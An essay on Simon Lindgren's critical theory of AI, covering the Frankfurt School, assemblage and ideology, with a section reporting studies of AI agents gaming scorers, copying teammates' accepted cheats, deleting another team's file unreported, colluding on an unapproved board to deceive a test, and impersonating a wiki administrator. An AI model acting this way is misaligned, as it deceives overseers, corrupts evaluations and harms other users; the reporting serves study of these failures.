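# Simon Lindgren's critical theory of AI and its challenge to AI ethics and safety

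## Simon Lindgren's work and the critical theory behind it

Simon Lindgren is a professor of sociology at Umeå University in Sweden who studies politics and power in digital society. In *Critical Theory of AI*, which Polity Press published in October 2023, he treats artificial intelligence as a product of social power and of ideology (ideas and practices that make a particular social order seem natural or inevitable). He also argues that people debating the ethics of AI ask too little. The book takes its title from critical theory, a tradition of social theory that analyses domination in order to help people free themselves from it. The tradition began in Germany in the 1930s with the Frankfurt School, the group around Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, which Jürgen Habermas later joined.

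AI ethics is work on principles such as fairness, transparency and responsibility for AI systems. AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including those that act against their developers' intentions. Some of this work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Lindgren's declared target is AI ethics. According to the publisher's description, carried by the Norwegian bookseller Akademika, social analysis of AI risks being reduced to "ethics", "responsibility" and "fairness", when these issues require an analysis of power and conflict. The description doesn't mention AI safety or extinction, so readers who apply the critique to those subjects are extending it.

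### Career and books

Lindgren came to AI from the study of online politics. According to Umeå University's *Simon Lindgren* page, he studies politics, power and resistance where society meets digital technology. He uses critical discourse analysis (reading texts for the power relations they help to sustain), computational text analysis and social network analysis. He directs DIGSUM, the university's Centre for Digital Social Research. Sociologists there work with lawyers, economists, psychologists and informatics researchers, and one group studies AI and society, according to Umeå University's *Centre for Digital Social Research* page. Lindgren is also editor in chief of the open-access Journal of Digital Social Research, whose core editors come from DIGSUM, according to the journal's *Editorial Team* page.

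Lindgren's first book in this area, *New Noise* (2013), is about online subcultures on the border between pop culture and politics. It develops a cultural theory of social movements from cases of digital piracy, online activism and remix culture. The media scholar David Gauntlett, in *My foreword to 'New Noise' by Simon Lindgren*, picked out its data-mining technique, Connected Concept Analysis, as an innovation. *Digital Media and Society* (2017) is a textbook on what it means to live in a digital society, and its third edition covers generative AI, large language models and deepfakes. *Data Theory* (2020) is about combining interpretive sociology with computational methods. In 2023 Lindgren edited the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the questions and concepts that critical researchers can bring to AI. *Critical Theory of AI* came out in October 2023,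 with a copyright date of 2024.

*Critical Theory of AI* has eight chapters in a little over 200 pages. The first two are "AI and critical theory" and "AI assemblage", an assemblage being a shifting arrangement of machines, people, firms, laws and ideas that produces effects together. The other six are "Ideology behind AI", "Ideology within AI", "Social machines", "AI at work", "AI subjects" and "AI in the loop". The publisher presents the book as a guide to contentious areas where AI and politics meet, using critical theories both to argue for criticising AI and to show how to do it. The book is more a demonstration of tools than a single theory of AI, which helps explain why it draws on so many thinkers.

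Lindgren has continued to work on the subject. *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research* (Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren, 2024) examines how a sample of critical writing on AI, drawn from the Scopus index of academic literature, treats class and capitalism. In May 2025 Lindgren spoke at Umeå University's *TAIGA Seminar on Critical Theory and AI with Simon Lindgren* (2025) about how critical theory could give AI researchers from different disciplines common ground. The university's publication list also includes his chapters in 2025 handbooks of progressive politics and of computational social science, and a 2026 article with Felicia Lundstedt in the *Journal of Computational Social Science*.

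### Traditional and critical theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) reserves the narrow sense of "critical theory" for the Frankfurt School. A broader sense covers feminist theory, critical race theory and postcolonial theory, and a third includes French thinkers such as Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. The Frankfurt School's founders started from a problem in Marx, who had expected industrial workers to transform capitalist society. In Germany in the early 1930s, many of those workers were about to embrace fascism. Horkheimer, who had just become director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, wanted to know why. He and his colleagues added Freud's psychology and Max Weber's sociology to Marx's economics. They also combined theory with empirical work, as Lindgren now combines social theory with computation. For *The Authoritarian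 Personality* (1950), Adorno and a team of psychologists at Berkeley scored people's attitudes on an "F-scale" to find out who might be open to fascist appeals.

Horkheimer's 1937 essay *Traditional and Critical Theory* (English edition, 2002) begins with the ordinary scientific idea of a theory: a set of linked propositions, a few of them basic and the rest derived, which researchers check against the facts. Historians reason this way too. When they claim that a statesman's policy caused a war, they mean that, given what we know about economies, societies and minds, something else would have happened without it. In general terms, they expect *q* if conditions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* hold, and *r* if *d* is absent.

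Horkheimer accepts this as a tool, and he grants that such work could belong to a more just society as well as to the present one. He objects to the belief that knowledge takes this form by nature, independent of history. He points out that astronomers hardly mentioned the Copernican system in the sixteenth century, but that it became a revolutionary force in the seventeenth. Its greater simplicity cannot explain the timing, since it had been simpler all along; Horkheimer attributes the change to the wider rise of mechanistic thinking. History also shapes the facts, because fields, villages and cotton bear the marks of human work, and people's ways of seeing and hearing have developed along with their society. A researcher who takes the facts as given therefore takes much of the social order as given too.

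Critical activity has society itself as its object. Its aim, Horkheimer writes, "is not simply to eliminate one or other abuse", because the critic sees the abuses as a necessary result of how people have organised society. The critic even distrusts words like "better", "useful" and "productive" in their current meanings. This suspicion rests on the hopeful premise that, since human action produced the division of labour and the class structure, people could decide about them deliberately instead of putting up with them as if they were beyond human control.

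A traditional study of a hiring algorithm might measure whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and look for a way to close the gap. A critical theorist would also ask why employers sort applicants by machine at all, who gains from it, and who decided what "qualified" means. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. DIGSUM says its AI and society group aims to produce research that will make future systems more sensitive to the social settings in which people use them. Such research would improve one part of society, which by Horkheimer's standard is far from challenging the whole, but it is a sensible aim for a research centre.

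A critic who distrusts the prevailing idea of "better" needs another standard. Horkheimer calls this standard "reasonable conditions of life", and elsewhere he speaks of abolishing social injustice. Few people would disagree with either, but neither phrase settles an argument between people who both think they are being reasonable.

### Instrumental reason and technology

Horkheimer's next answer, developed with Adorno, was bleaker. They wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* during the Second World War, circulated it in 1944 and published it in 1947. Its central idea is instrumental reason, which is working out the most efficient way to reach an end without asking whether the end is worth having. They argue that people set out to master nature so that they would no longer fear it, and that calculation helped them do so. Capitalist production and modern bureaucracy then required even more of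 it. Eventually people used their reason mainly to fit into institutions they could not control, and lost the habit of judging those institutions. Meanwhile, the "culture industry", their term for the mass production of films, music and other entertainment for profit, kept people content.

If instrumental thinking has corrupted reason everywhere, then the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* is suspect too. Habermas made this objection, arguing that Horkheimer and Adorno needed to leave at least one rational standard intact to explain the corruption of the others. Some later readers defend the book as deliberate exaggeration, meant to make a familiar world look sick, and Amy Allen reads it as showing that reason and power are always entangled. Both defences attribute a more modest claim to the book. A reader who accepts them has reason to be suspicious when someone presents a new technology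 as progress, but still has to find out what is wrong with that particular technology.

Marcuse applied the argument to machines. In a 1941 essay he distinguished "technics", the apparatus of industry, transport and communication, from "technology", the whole social process that includes the apparatus and the people who direct it. He thought technics by itself could promote either authoritarianism or liberty. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) is much less willing to treat the apparatus by itself. He argues that domination used to be personal, since the slave depended on the master and the serf on the lord. In industrial society people depend on an "objective order of things", on economic laws and the market. That order itself results from domination, but it also raises the standard of living, so opposition to it comes to look irrational. This kind of domination needs no tyrant and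 works through the productive apparatus, as technology.

Marcuse argues that technology is political, even though the same machine can serve different ends. He accepts that an electronic computer can serve a capitalist administration as well as a socialist one, and he explains this neutrality through the history of science. Modern physics described nature in quantities and without purposes of its own, which left matter as something for people to control and use for any end. Employers did something similar to workers when they measured labour in units of time. Being available for any end is what people mean by neutrality, Marcuse argues, and in practice the ends come from whoever prevails in the society. Once technics becomes the universal form of production, it also shapes the culture in which people choose their ends. He writes, "The technological a priori is a political a priori", by which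 he means that approaching the world in advance as material for control is already taking a political position.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to any particular technology. Marcuse supports his case with remarks by physicists and philosophers of science, and does not study any machine. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, note that he hardly discussed specific technologies beyond passing references to televisions and cars, and that he pictured technology essentially as the standardised factory with its assembly line. Their own example is the washing machine, a profitable consumer product of industrial capitalism that has also relieved people, mostly women, of tedious work. Marcuse could have accommodated this example, because he thought that the same technology that serves a repressive society also carries other possibilities, and that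 a different society would give it different purposes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Herbert Marcuse*). But he did not explain how to get from one society to the other.

Habermas looked for the missing standard in conversation. His early work on the public sphere described an ideal, which he found emerging in eighteenth-century Europe, of citizens who meet as equals and yield only to the better argument. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he developed this into a theory of reason. He argued that people who talk in order to understand one another make claims that others can challenge, and commit themselves to giving reasons. Instrumental reason is then only one kind of reason, and critics have a standard by which to judge society. The theory also let Habermas explain more exactly what goes wrong in modern societies. He argued that markets and bureaucracies push into areas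 of life, such as upbringing and culture, that depend on people reaching an understanding, and that money and administrative power replace reasons there. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld.

In a 1968 essay, Habermas rejected Marcuse's hope for a new kind of science and technology. He saw technology as the technical control of nature, which was more or less neutral in that role but became ideological when politicians presented political questions as technical ones. Delanty and Harris find this contradictory, since it puts technology outside social life and also makes it a source of domination within social life. They also think the rise of social media has made Habermas's view completely out of date. They add that critical theorists after Habermas largely lost interest in technology, with Andrew Feenberg and Hartmut Rosa as the main exceptions. A critical theorist writing about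 AI in 2023 therefore had a rich tradition to draw on, but little recent work.

### Lindgren's broad use of the term

Lindgren fills this gap with theory from outside the Frankfurt School. Much of it is French, as Ove Christensen describes in *Algorithmic capitalism* (2023), a review of *Critical Theory of AI*. Lindgren takes from Foucault the idea that power and knowledge work together: institutions establish certain accounts as true, and those accounts limit how people can live. He takes "interpellation" from the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who used it for the process by which ideology addresses people as a certain kind of person and they come to recognise themselves in the address. He also draws on Bruno Latour, who studied scientists and engineers at work and observed that a man with a gun can do things that neither the man nor the gun could do alone. These ideas suit AI better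 than Marcuse's assembly line does, because a recommendation system sorts and addresses people, and its effects depend on what they do with it.

Christensen identifies a conflict within the wider canon Lindgren draws on. To explain what should be done, Lindgren turns to Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it in a practical discussion. Lindgren writes that, for AI, this means the moral basis of algorithmic systems must rest on the participation of the people those systems affect. But the French thinkers he has used up to that point doubt that any discussion can be free of power in the way this requires. Christensen calls the result an "unresolved duality" and thinks Lindgren should have raised it himself.

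He has a point, though mixing the two traditions isn't a mistake in itself. Nancy Fraser and Amy Allen, both prominent in later critical theory, have worked between Foucault and Habermas for years, and a researcher can reasonably use Foucault to study how power distorts a discussion and Habermas to describe what a fair one would require. But the combination still needs an argument. A firm that consults the people its system affects may have written the agenda, chosen the participants and decided in advance what counts as a reasonable objection, and Lindgren's readers need some way to tell that consultation from a real one. Christensen finds the same kind of mixing in Lindgren's use of the word "ideology".

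## AI as an assemblage and as ideology

Whether this mixing does any harm depends on why Lindgren uses the concept of ideology, and his use of it starts from a view of what AI is. He set out much of that view with Jonny Holmström, a colleague at Umeå University, in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They complain that the scientists who study AI are mostly the ones who build it. Researchers therefore tend to ask whether a system does what its makers intended, and seldom how it and society affect each other. The article offers four "building blocks" for research that would start from society.

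### Four building blocks

The first is to study humans and machines in context. Designers have watched people use computers since the 1980s, mostly to make the computers easier to use. Lindgren and Holmström keep the designers' insight that communication with a machine is a social and cultural process, but they want to go "far past issues of mere usability, fairness, and responsibility", a complaint the later book develops. They call AI "human-dependent rather than completely autonomous" because engineers build intentions and values into a system, and the system's behaviour then changes with its users' input.

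Their opening example is weak. They repeat Langdon Winner's story that the planner Robert Moses had New York's parkway bridges built low to discourage buses, and so the poor and black passengers who rode them, but the article they cite for it, by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, has "urban legends" in its title. Their general point, that a design can favour some people over others, doesn't depend on this example.

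The second building block is treating AI agents as social actors. It comes from actor-network theory, in which Latour, Michel Callon and John Law describe people and things in the same vocabulary. A social relation arises whenever the actions of one entity affect the actions of another, so a bot can take part in one. The most useful concept here is Latour's "delegation", in which people hand a task to an artefact that then shapes what they do. In the 1992 essay that Lindgren and Holmström quote, Latour discusses an automatic door-closer, which does the work of a porter. Small children and old people can't push against it, so it also determines who gets in unaided, although nobody delegated that task to it.

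The third block is AI as a social construction. Lindgren and Holmström mean that people use shared assumptions, images and stories to negotiate what the word "AI" covers and what the technology is good for, and that the outcome affects how they use it. Managers who think of a scoring program as an expert, for example, will give it more weight than managers who think of it as a filing system.

The last block concerns research itself. "Datafication", the conversion of more and more of life into data, changes what sociologists study and what they find worth studying, because large datasets lead them to focus on what has already been counted. Platforms can also change what outsiders can see. Lindgren and Holmström recommend combining computational methods with interpretation and fieldwork, and sometimes not using the data.

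### From building blocks to assemblage

Lindgren and Holmström make this case without the word "assemblage", which Lindgren adopts in *Critical Theory of AI*. In the book's second chapter, he treats definitions of AI as tools and declines to join the dispute over what AI truly is. A computer scientist's definition is useful for building AI, but not for analysing the processes of power and subordination that AI sets in motion.

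Lindgren takes his own definition of AI from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who held that a tool exists only in relation to the mixtures of people and things that it makes possible, or that make it possible. What they call an assemblage has two sides, content and expression. For AI, the content includes computers, scientists, big business and the hopes that drive them. Expression consists of the statements and classifications that change what people and things count as. A judge's guilty verdict, for example, greatly changes a defendant's life without changing the defendant's body. Lindgren argues that AI both consists of things and, like the verdict, does things.

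Deleuze and Guattari's theory is notoriously hard to apply, and Lindgren prefers the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's tidier version, while noting that not all admirers of Deleuze like it. In DeLanda's version, society consists of "assemblages of assemblages" at different scales, which can all affect one another directly. AI is one assemblage and interacts with others such as the economy, social classes and the natural environment.

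Lindgren also uses Foucault's closely related term "apparatus" (*dispositif*). An apparatus is a network of laws, institutions, buildings, moral ideas and scientific statements through which a society deals with a pressing problem, such as crime or madness. "Assemblage" emphasizes how loosely the parts are connected, while "apparatus" emphasizes the purpose they come to serve and the knowledge they produce.

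Lindgren's list of the parts that make up AI runs from hardware and algorithms to governments and cities. An account this broad can explain a given outcome only if it identifies which parts made a difference to it.

### An automated welfare decision

Suppose a welfare agency uses a computer model to choose which housing-benefit claims its staff should check for fraud. One claimant, a cleaner with irregular hours, gets a high score, and the agency suspends her payments while it investigates.

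Legislators defined the difference between fraud and an honest mistake. The finance ministry set a savings target, which gave the agency a reason to look for overpayments but not for people who had never claimed what they were owed. A software firm supplied the model that scores each new claim, under a contract that keeps its workings secret, so the staff can't explain a score. Earlier caseworkers supplied the training data, which consists of files on the claims they chose to investigate. A manager set the cut-off score based on how many checks the staff could do in a month. The caseworker has ten minutes per file and sees the score first. The claimant's employer reports her wages late, which makes her income look inconsistent. A widespread belief that computers are impartial makes the caseworker reluctant to overrule the score.

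The agency has delegated suspicion, in Latour's sense, to the model, which has in turn changed the caseworker's job from forming a judgement to approving or contesting one. Foucault's term also draws attention to how "high-risk claimant" has become a kind of person, about whom the agency has statistics, training courses and annual reports. Officials will cite that knowledge when they defend the system.

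An analyst can test the account by changing one part at a time. A higher cut-off would let the cleaner keep her money. Giving the caseworker an hour per file might have the same effect, as might a law forbidding the agency to suspend payments before it finishes investigating. This is the if-then reasoning that Horkheimer assigned to traditional theory, and the critical analyst needs it too. The assemblage view adds a reason to test the ministry and the law along with the model.

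The word "assemblage" may hide the people involved. Mark Carrigan's blog post *How do we visualise an assemblage?* (2023) highlights a passage in which Lindgren addresses this concern. Lindgren quotes Tarleton Gillespie, a scholar of online platforms, on the people who clean the data and tune the parameters, then cites the anthropologist Nick Seaver's picture of algorithms as huge networked boxes with "hundreds of hands reaching into them". The picture helps, but it doesn't distinguish between the people involved. The minister who set the savings target had more power over the outcome than the caseworker did, and more time to think about it. A list of an assemblage's parts can't be used to assign responsibility unless it ranks them, and an unranked list would suit a software firm facing a lawsuit.

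### Ideology behind AI and within it

The belief in the impartial computer is part of what Lindgren's chapter title calls the "Ideology behind AI". This ideology covers the ideas that lead people to build, buy and accept AI: that it is progress, that it is inevitable, and that its powers are close to magical. In the second chapter, he cites the media scholar Amanda Lagerkvist, who argues that AI now appears as a message about the future that eclipses other possible futures. A minister who believes that automation is inevitable will choose between systems without asking whether to buy one.

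The next chapter, "Ideology within AI", is about social hierarchies that engineers build into data and categories, often without meaning to. This can happen with the welfare agency's files. Suppose two districts have 1,000 claimants each, and 5% cheat in both. Caseworkers distrust the first district, so they check 400 claims there and find about 20 cases of fraud, but they check only 100 in the second and find about 5. If the engineers train the model on cases per claimant, the first district looks four times as fraudulent. The agency sends even more investigators there, and next year's files seem to justify this decision.

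A competent statistician would divide by the number of checks instead, find 5% in both districts, and correct the model. So ordinary technical work, which people in AI ethics already do, can correct part of the ideology within AI. But the statistician can't correct for the agency's lack of data on underpayment. Nobody asked for any, because the ministry wanted savings. In this case the ideology behind the system determined what could get inside it, which is the best reason for keeping Lindgren's two categories together.

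Lindgren's own conclusions about what lies within AI are harsher. According to *Algorithmic capitalism*, Christensen's review, he finds that an industry which celebrates disruption has generally served the powerful, and he takes up Yarden Katz's argument that AI is a "technology of whiteness" that imitates and serves the logic of white supremacy. Biased files in a welfare office are weak evidence for such a broad claim. They show how a hierarchy can enter a system, but every other system needs its own investigation.

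Interpellation connects both kinds of ideology to the individual. Althusser's example was a police officer who shouts "Hey, you there!" By turning round, a person accepts that the shout was meant for them. Lindgren writes that AI interpellates people into relations of success, failure, precarity and discrimination. The cleaner receives a letter saying that the agency has selected her claim for review. She collects her payslips, apologises for the gaps, and starts to act like a suspect who must prove her innocence. If she then decides that claiming is not worth the humiliation, the system has changed her conduct without finding that she did anything wrong.

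Interpellation doesn't predict how she will respond, and she might just as well get angry and appeal. The concept also fits secret scoring badly. Lindgren quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil on "secret models wielding arbitrary punishments", but a person whom a bank's model quietly removes from a mailing list is never addressed and has nothing to respond to. The harm lies in the sorting, which delegation describes better.

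### Can a machine be an actor?

Lindgren and Holmström say that researchers must see human and technological actors as social actors "on equal terms". In the book, Lindgren insists that technology is not an autonomous force and that researchers must understand it in relation to political economy, the study of how ownership, labour and state power shape what is produced and who gains. He contradicts himself if both statements are about how much power machines have.

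Lindgren's own work contains most of the answer. Power delegated to a technology is real, as when the door in Latour's example keeps a grandmother out, but it still depends on the people who delegated it. Christensen reads the book this way, as saying that technologies can influence their surroundings but do not determine what society becomes. Lindgren and Holmström still need to limit what they mean by "equal", and they don't. Treating people and technologies as equal makes sense when describing a situation, because anything that changes what others do belongs in the account, whether it is a manager or a cut-off score. It doesn't make sense when deciding who is accountable, because a court can ask a manager for reasons and punish a lie but can't do either to a cut-off score.

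Some critics would prefer to stop using words like "agency" and "autonomy" for machines altogether. When officials write that AI helped to fight the Covid-19 pandemic, they leave out the people who developed, funded and used the software, and readers are left thinking that AI acts on its own. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, makes a similar complaint about AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. He calls talk of agents "going rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

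Yet Moody needs verbs of action to tell the story. He reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated humans. They also opened an account that looked like the administrator's, replacing one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. These actions were unauthorised, so "OpenAI's engineers impersonated the administrator" would be false. He also reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident many months before it came out, and here the right subject is the people. A ban on agency words would make it hard to report what the agents did, though careless use of those words makes it easy to miss what people at OpenAI knew. Lindgren's vocabulary can express both facts if the writer always specifies who or what acted.

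### Two meanings of ideology

Christensen objects that Lindgren uses "ideology" in two senses without saying that they conflict. In the Marxist sense, ideology is false consciousness, where the powerful benefit because other people believe something untrue. In the sense Christensen associates with Foucault, it is the set of values that circulate together with knowledge and power. The conflict is serious because a critic must have access to the truth to call a belief false. Foucault distrusted the word "ideology" because it always implies a contrast with something that is supposed to be simply true.

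According to Christensen, Lindgren offers no reply, so a defender has to construct one. The best source is Althusser, whom Lindgren already uses. For Althusser, ideology lies in practices, such as kneeling in church or turning round when hailed in the street, as much as in beliefs. An idea can then be ideological, in the sense of making a social order seem natural, whether or not it is true. The false claim that computers are impartial and the true statement that a claimant has a high risk score both support the same order. A critic can therefore ask separately whether a statement is correct and what it does for whom, and needs the Marxist sense of ideology only for the first question.

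Using both senses of ideology together also handles a case that neither can handle alone. The claim that "AI is inevitable" may be false when a minister first makes it, but if every agency buys AI because it expects every other agency to do so, the belief helps make itself true. A critic who looks only for errors will then have nothing to object to, and one who traces only the effects of power can't say that there was ever a choice.

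If an ideological statement can be true, as this reply allows, calling it ideological is no longer an objection, and the critic has to explain separately what is wrong with the order it supports. Lindgren turns to Habermas for this explanation, which brings back Christensen's other objection, that Habermas and the French thinkers don't fit together. Again, a defender could reply, though Lindgren does not, that Habermas's rule can work as a test that systems fail. For example, nobody consulted the claimants about the fraud model, and a critic can point this out without believing that a perfectly free discussion has ever taken place.

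### When AI agents cheat

Current AI agents are harder to fit into the assemblage account than a scoring model is, because they choose many of their own steps. They also cheat by satisfying the automatic scorer without properly doing the task, which is usually called "reward hacking". The security firm Gray Swan tested 20 models on ordinary tasks and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. In one of the test's 25 scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

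Delegation describes the general problem well. Developers hand the judgement "is this good work?" to a scoring program, so an agent can do well by passing the program's checks. But every model in the test faced the same scenarios. What the two Gemini models shared, including their owner, its shareholders and the race with its rivals, can't by itself explain why one cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. Faisal warns that the margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but they would have to be far wider to close the gap between the Gemini models' rates of 8% and 63%.

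A defender of Lindgren could answer that a model is an assemblage too. Google's staff chose the data, the training tasks and the behaviour to reward, and they may have chosen differently for the two models. DeLanda's idea of assemblages within assemblages allows this answer. But Lindgren also makes a more radical claim, taken from Deleuze and Guattari, that we can't see the computers or algorithms that drive AI "as individual entities", and we have to see models that way to compare them. Even in DeLanda's version, the theory only helps us guess where the cause might be. To find it, someone has to change one element of the training, keep the others fixed and test the resulting models.

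The strongest evidence for the assemblage view comes from experiments that kept the model fixed and changed its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it, and told them not to write code just to pass that test. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. The share that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

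Small changes in wording had large effects. The team instructions included a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid removed it, team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases, while single agents who were given the sentence cheated in 30 of 68. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 96% copied it, but only 68% did so if the record also mentioned that auditors had later overturned the decision. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. This is close to what Lindgren means by the social shaping of technology, except that most of the "society" here consists of other machines. Vaid also considers a simpler explanation, that the record showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Consistent with this, most agents copied even cheats marked as rejected.

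The same experiments show that a model's surroundings don't fully explain whether it cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But it did cheat in about 4% of Gray Swan's runs, and Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. No single number describes how much a model cheats, because the rate depends on both the model and the setting. A tester who varies only one will miss the effect of the other.

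Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the scorer of a cybersecurity test. The agents should have been working on the test in isolation. Testing them one at a time would not have revealed this collective behavior.

Studying the model itself means looking inside it as well as counting how often it cheats. Vaid trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when Llama-3.1-8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent with explicit permission, the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap and the model is small, so this is only a hint that the label registers as permission. Vaid could run this test because Meta lets anyone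 download Llama. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra are closed, so outside researchers can't do the same unless Google or OpenAI gives them access.

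## Lindgren's place among critics of AI

Lindgren's *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*, with 76 chapters by 127 authors, is the easiest place to see the field he works in. In chapter 49, the researcher Ana Pop Stefanija describes investigating the data that several technology companies held about her. People can ask for such data even when they can't look inside a company's AI models. She found ways to get hers, but almost no way to learn what the companies' systems would do with it.

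### The Handbook

Lindgren writes in his introduction that researchers need to push the analysis of AI "much further into critical territory". He also calls AI an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word that very different groups can unite behind because it no longer has a definite meaning.

Seven parts follow the introduction. The first has 15 chapters on concepts, including one by Lindgren and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum on AI solutionism, the habit of treating social problems as problems that AI can solve. The next four parts have 9 chapters on the stories people tell about AI, 8 on its political economy, 11 on transparency, ethics and regulation, and 11 on bias and discrimination. The sixth part, on politics and activism, has only 5 chapters, a small share for a tradition whose aim is to help people free themselves. The last part has 16, many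 of them on particular settings such as policing, health care and education.

Rudolph (2024), in *Book review of Lindgren, Simon (Ed., 2023)*, recommends the Handbook "highly and unreservedly" despite listing several reservations. He finds some of the writing harder to read than it needs to be. Of the 127 authors, 123 are based in Western countries, two in South Africa, one in Japan and one in India. Rudolph accepts that contributors from elsewhere must have been hard to find. He is less forgiving about China, which he calls an AI superpower, because none of the authors are based there and the index lists only one page for it.

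This gap weakens the Handbook's account of capitalism. Several contributors trace AI's harms to the pursuit of profit. In China, private companies build AI under the close supervision of the Communist Party, so a comparison would help separate the effects of profit from those of state power.

Rudolph also found almost nothing on generative AI, and only one mention of ChatGPT in the index. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which was late for a book of this size to cover it. Even so, Kajava and Sawhney (2023) discuss GPT-4 in their Handbook chapter, *Language of algorithms*, and warn that people more easily credit such models with intelligence, and even sentience, as the models become more powerful. A year later, the journal that Lindgren edits devoted a special issue to generative AI. In its introduction, *(Un)stable diffusions*, McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) argue that AI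 companies depend on the public in two ways. The companies train their models on material the public produced, and they probably couldn't afford the computing without public excitement.

### Where other critics locate the problem

Other well-known critics also blame AI's harms on something larger than AI, but disagree about what that is. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) blames extraction. The AI industry takes minerals from the ground, labour from badly paid workers and data from nearly everyone, and Crawford argues that the resulting systems serve a few people at the expense of the many. She told MIT Technology Review (2021) that she wanted to show AI as "neither artificial nor intelligent", a phrase Lindgren takes up in his introduction to the Handbook. The claim that AI isn't intelligent is hard to defend now that AI systems do a good deal of expert work, but Crawford's argument about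 whom AI harms doesn't depend on it.

Her remedy is to ask why anyone should use AI for a task before asking how to use it well. Turning Point's *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI* (2024), a review of the book, recommends starting with the "power infrastructure" that makes AI possible and prefers the phrase "AI Power" to "AI Ethics".

Shoshana Zuboff blames a business model she calls surveillance capitalism. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that companies record far more about their users than their services require, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions, which gives them a reason to steer people towards the predicted behaviour. She looks to democratic governments for new laws, because she thinks existing privacy and competition laws don't address the model's core practices. She considers surveillance capitalism a "rogue mutation"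 of capitalism, so a legislature could in principle remove it and leave a healthier capitalism behind. Lindgren has less reason to expect that, because he, with Petter Ericson and Roel Dobbe, describes present-day AI as inherently tied to digital capitalism.

Zuboff's theory explains little about the welfare agency that scores housing-benefit claims for fraud, since the agency doesn't sell its predictions. Dan McQuillan's theory fits the agency much better. In *Resisting AI* (2022), he describes AI as "supercharged bureaucracy" that intensifies the everyday cruelties of systems such as welfare. Like Lindgren, he uses the word "apparatus" for the combination of technology, institutions and ideology, but he gives more weight to what the calculations do. AI ranks people and optimises the use of scarce resources, which makes it attractive to governments that want to ration help. McQuillan fears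 that in a severe crisis, AI could make it easier to treat some groups as disposable. He argues that AI lends itself to solutions that lead towards fascism, not that AI itself is fascist.

McQuillan thinks that ethical principles, regulation and technical fixes do little to prevent this, so he wants people to resist AI. Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren classify his position as "overall rejection" and attribute to him the view that any tactic for slowing or sabotaging AI is valid. This leaves out much of his programme, which he says "goes beyond refusal". He also proposes mutual aid, workers' councils in the AI industry, and people's councils that would bring workers and communities together to push for alternatives.

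Progress in AI weakens one part of Lindgren's argument and strengthens another. He says that AI is fragile and that its failures mostly hurt people who are already marginalised, but this becomes less persuasive as models improve. He also says that AI suits governments that want to ration help. That concern becomes more serious, because an agency can enforce a harsh rule more thoroughly with a model that makes fewer mistakes.

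Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, deals with the generative AI that the Handbook mostly missed. He argues that machines now produce so much text, music and imagery that people are losing the means to tell what is authentic. He calls this "the Inversion", after a fear among some YouTube engineers in 2013 that the site's fraud-detection system would start treating bots as real and humans as fake, because bots by then made up half the traffic.

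Berry's best example is streaming fraud. Someone uses software to generate large amounts of background music, has a network of fake listeners play it, and collects the payments. By one estimate he cites, up to 10% of all streams in 2021 may have been fake.

Berry traces the Inversion to "computational capitalism", which makes money by capturing people's capacity to think and create. He wants people to redirect computing towards democratic ends, for example through social networks that no single company owns, rather than give up AI. He also recommends "constellational analysis", which means studying a system's training data, mathematics, interface, labour and aesthetics together. This is close to Lindgren's assemblage, with more attention to art.

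Berry has much weaker support for his larger claim that human consciousness is itself becoming partly synthetic. He notes that Meta was removing 1.6 billion fake accounts a quarter in 2022, and suggests that artificial engagement may exceed human engagement. But a count of deleted accounts doesn't show how much of the remaining activity is human. Berry also faces the difficulty that Habermas found in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. If AI has reshaped people's critical faculties, it has presumably reshaped Berry's too. He raises this problem himself, and responds by calling for new methods of critique.

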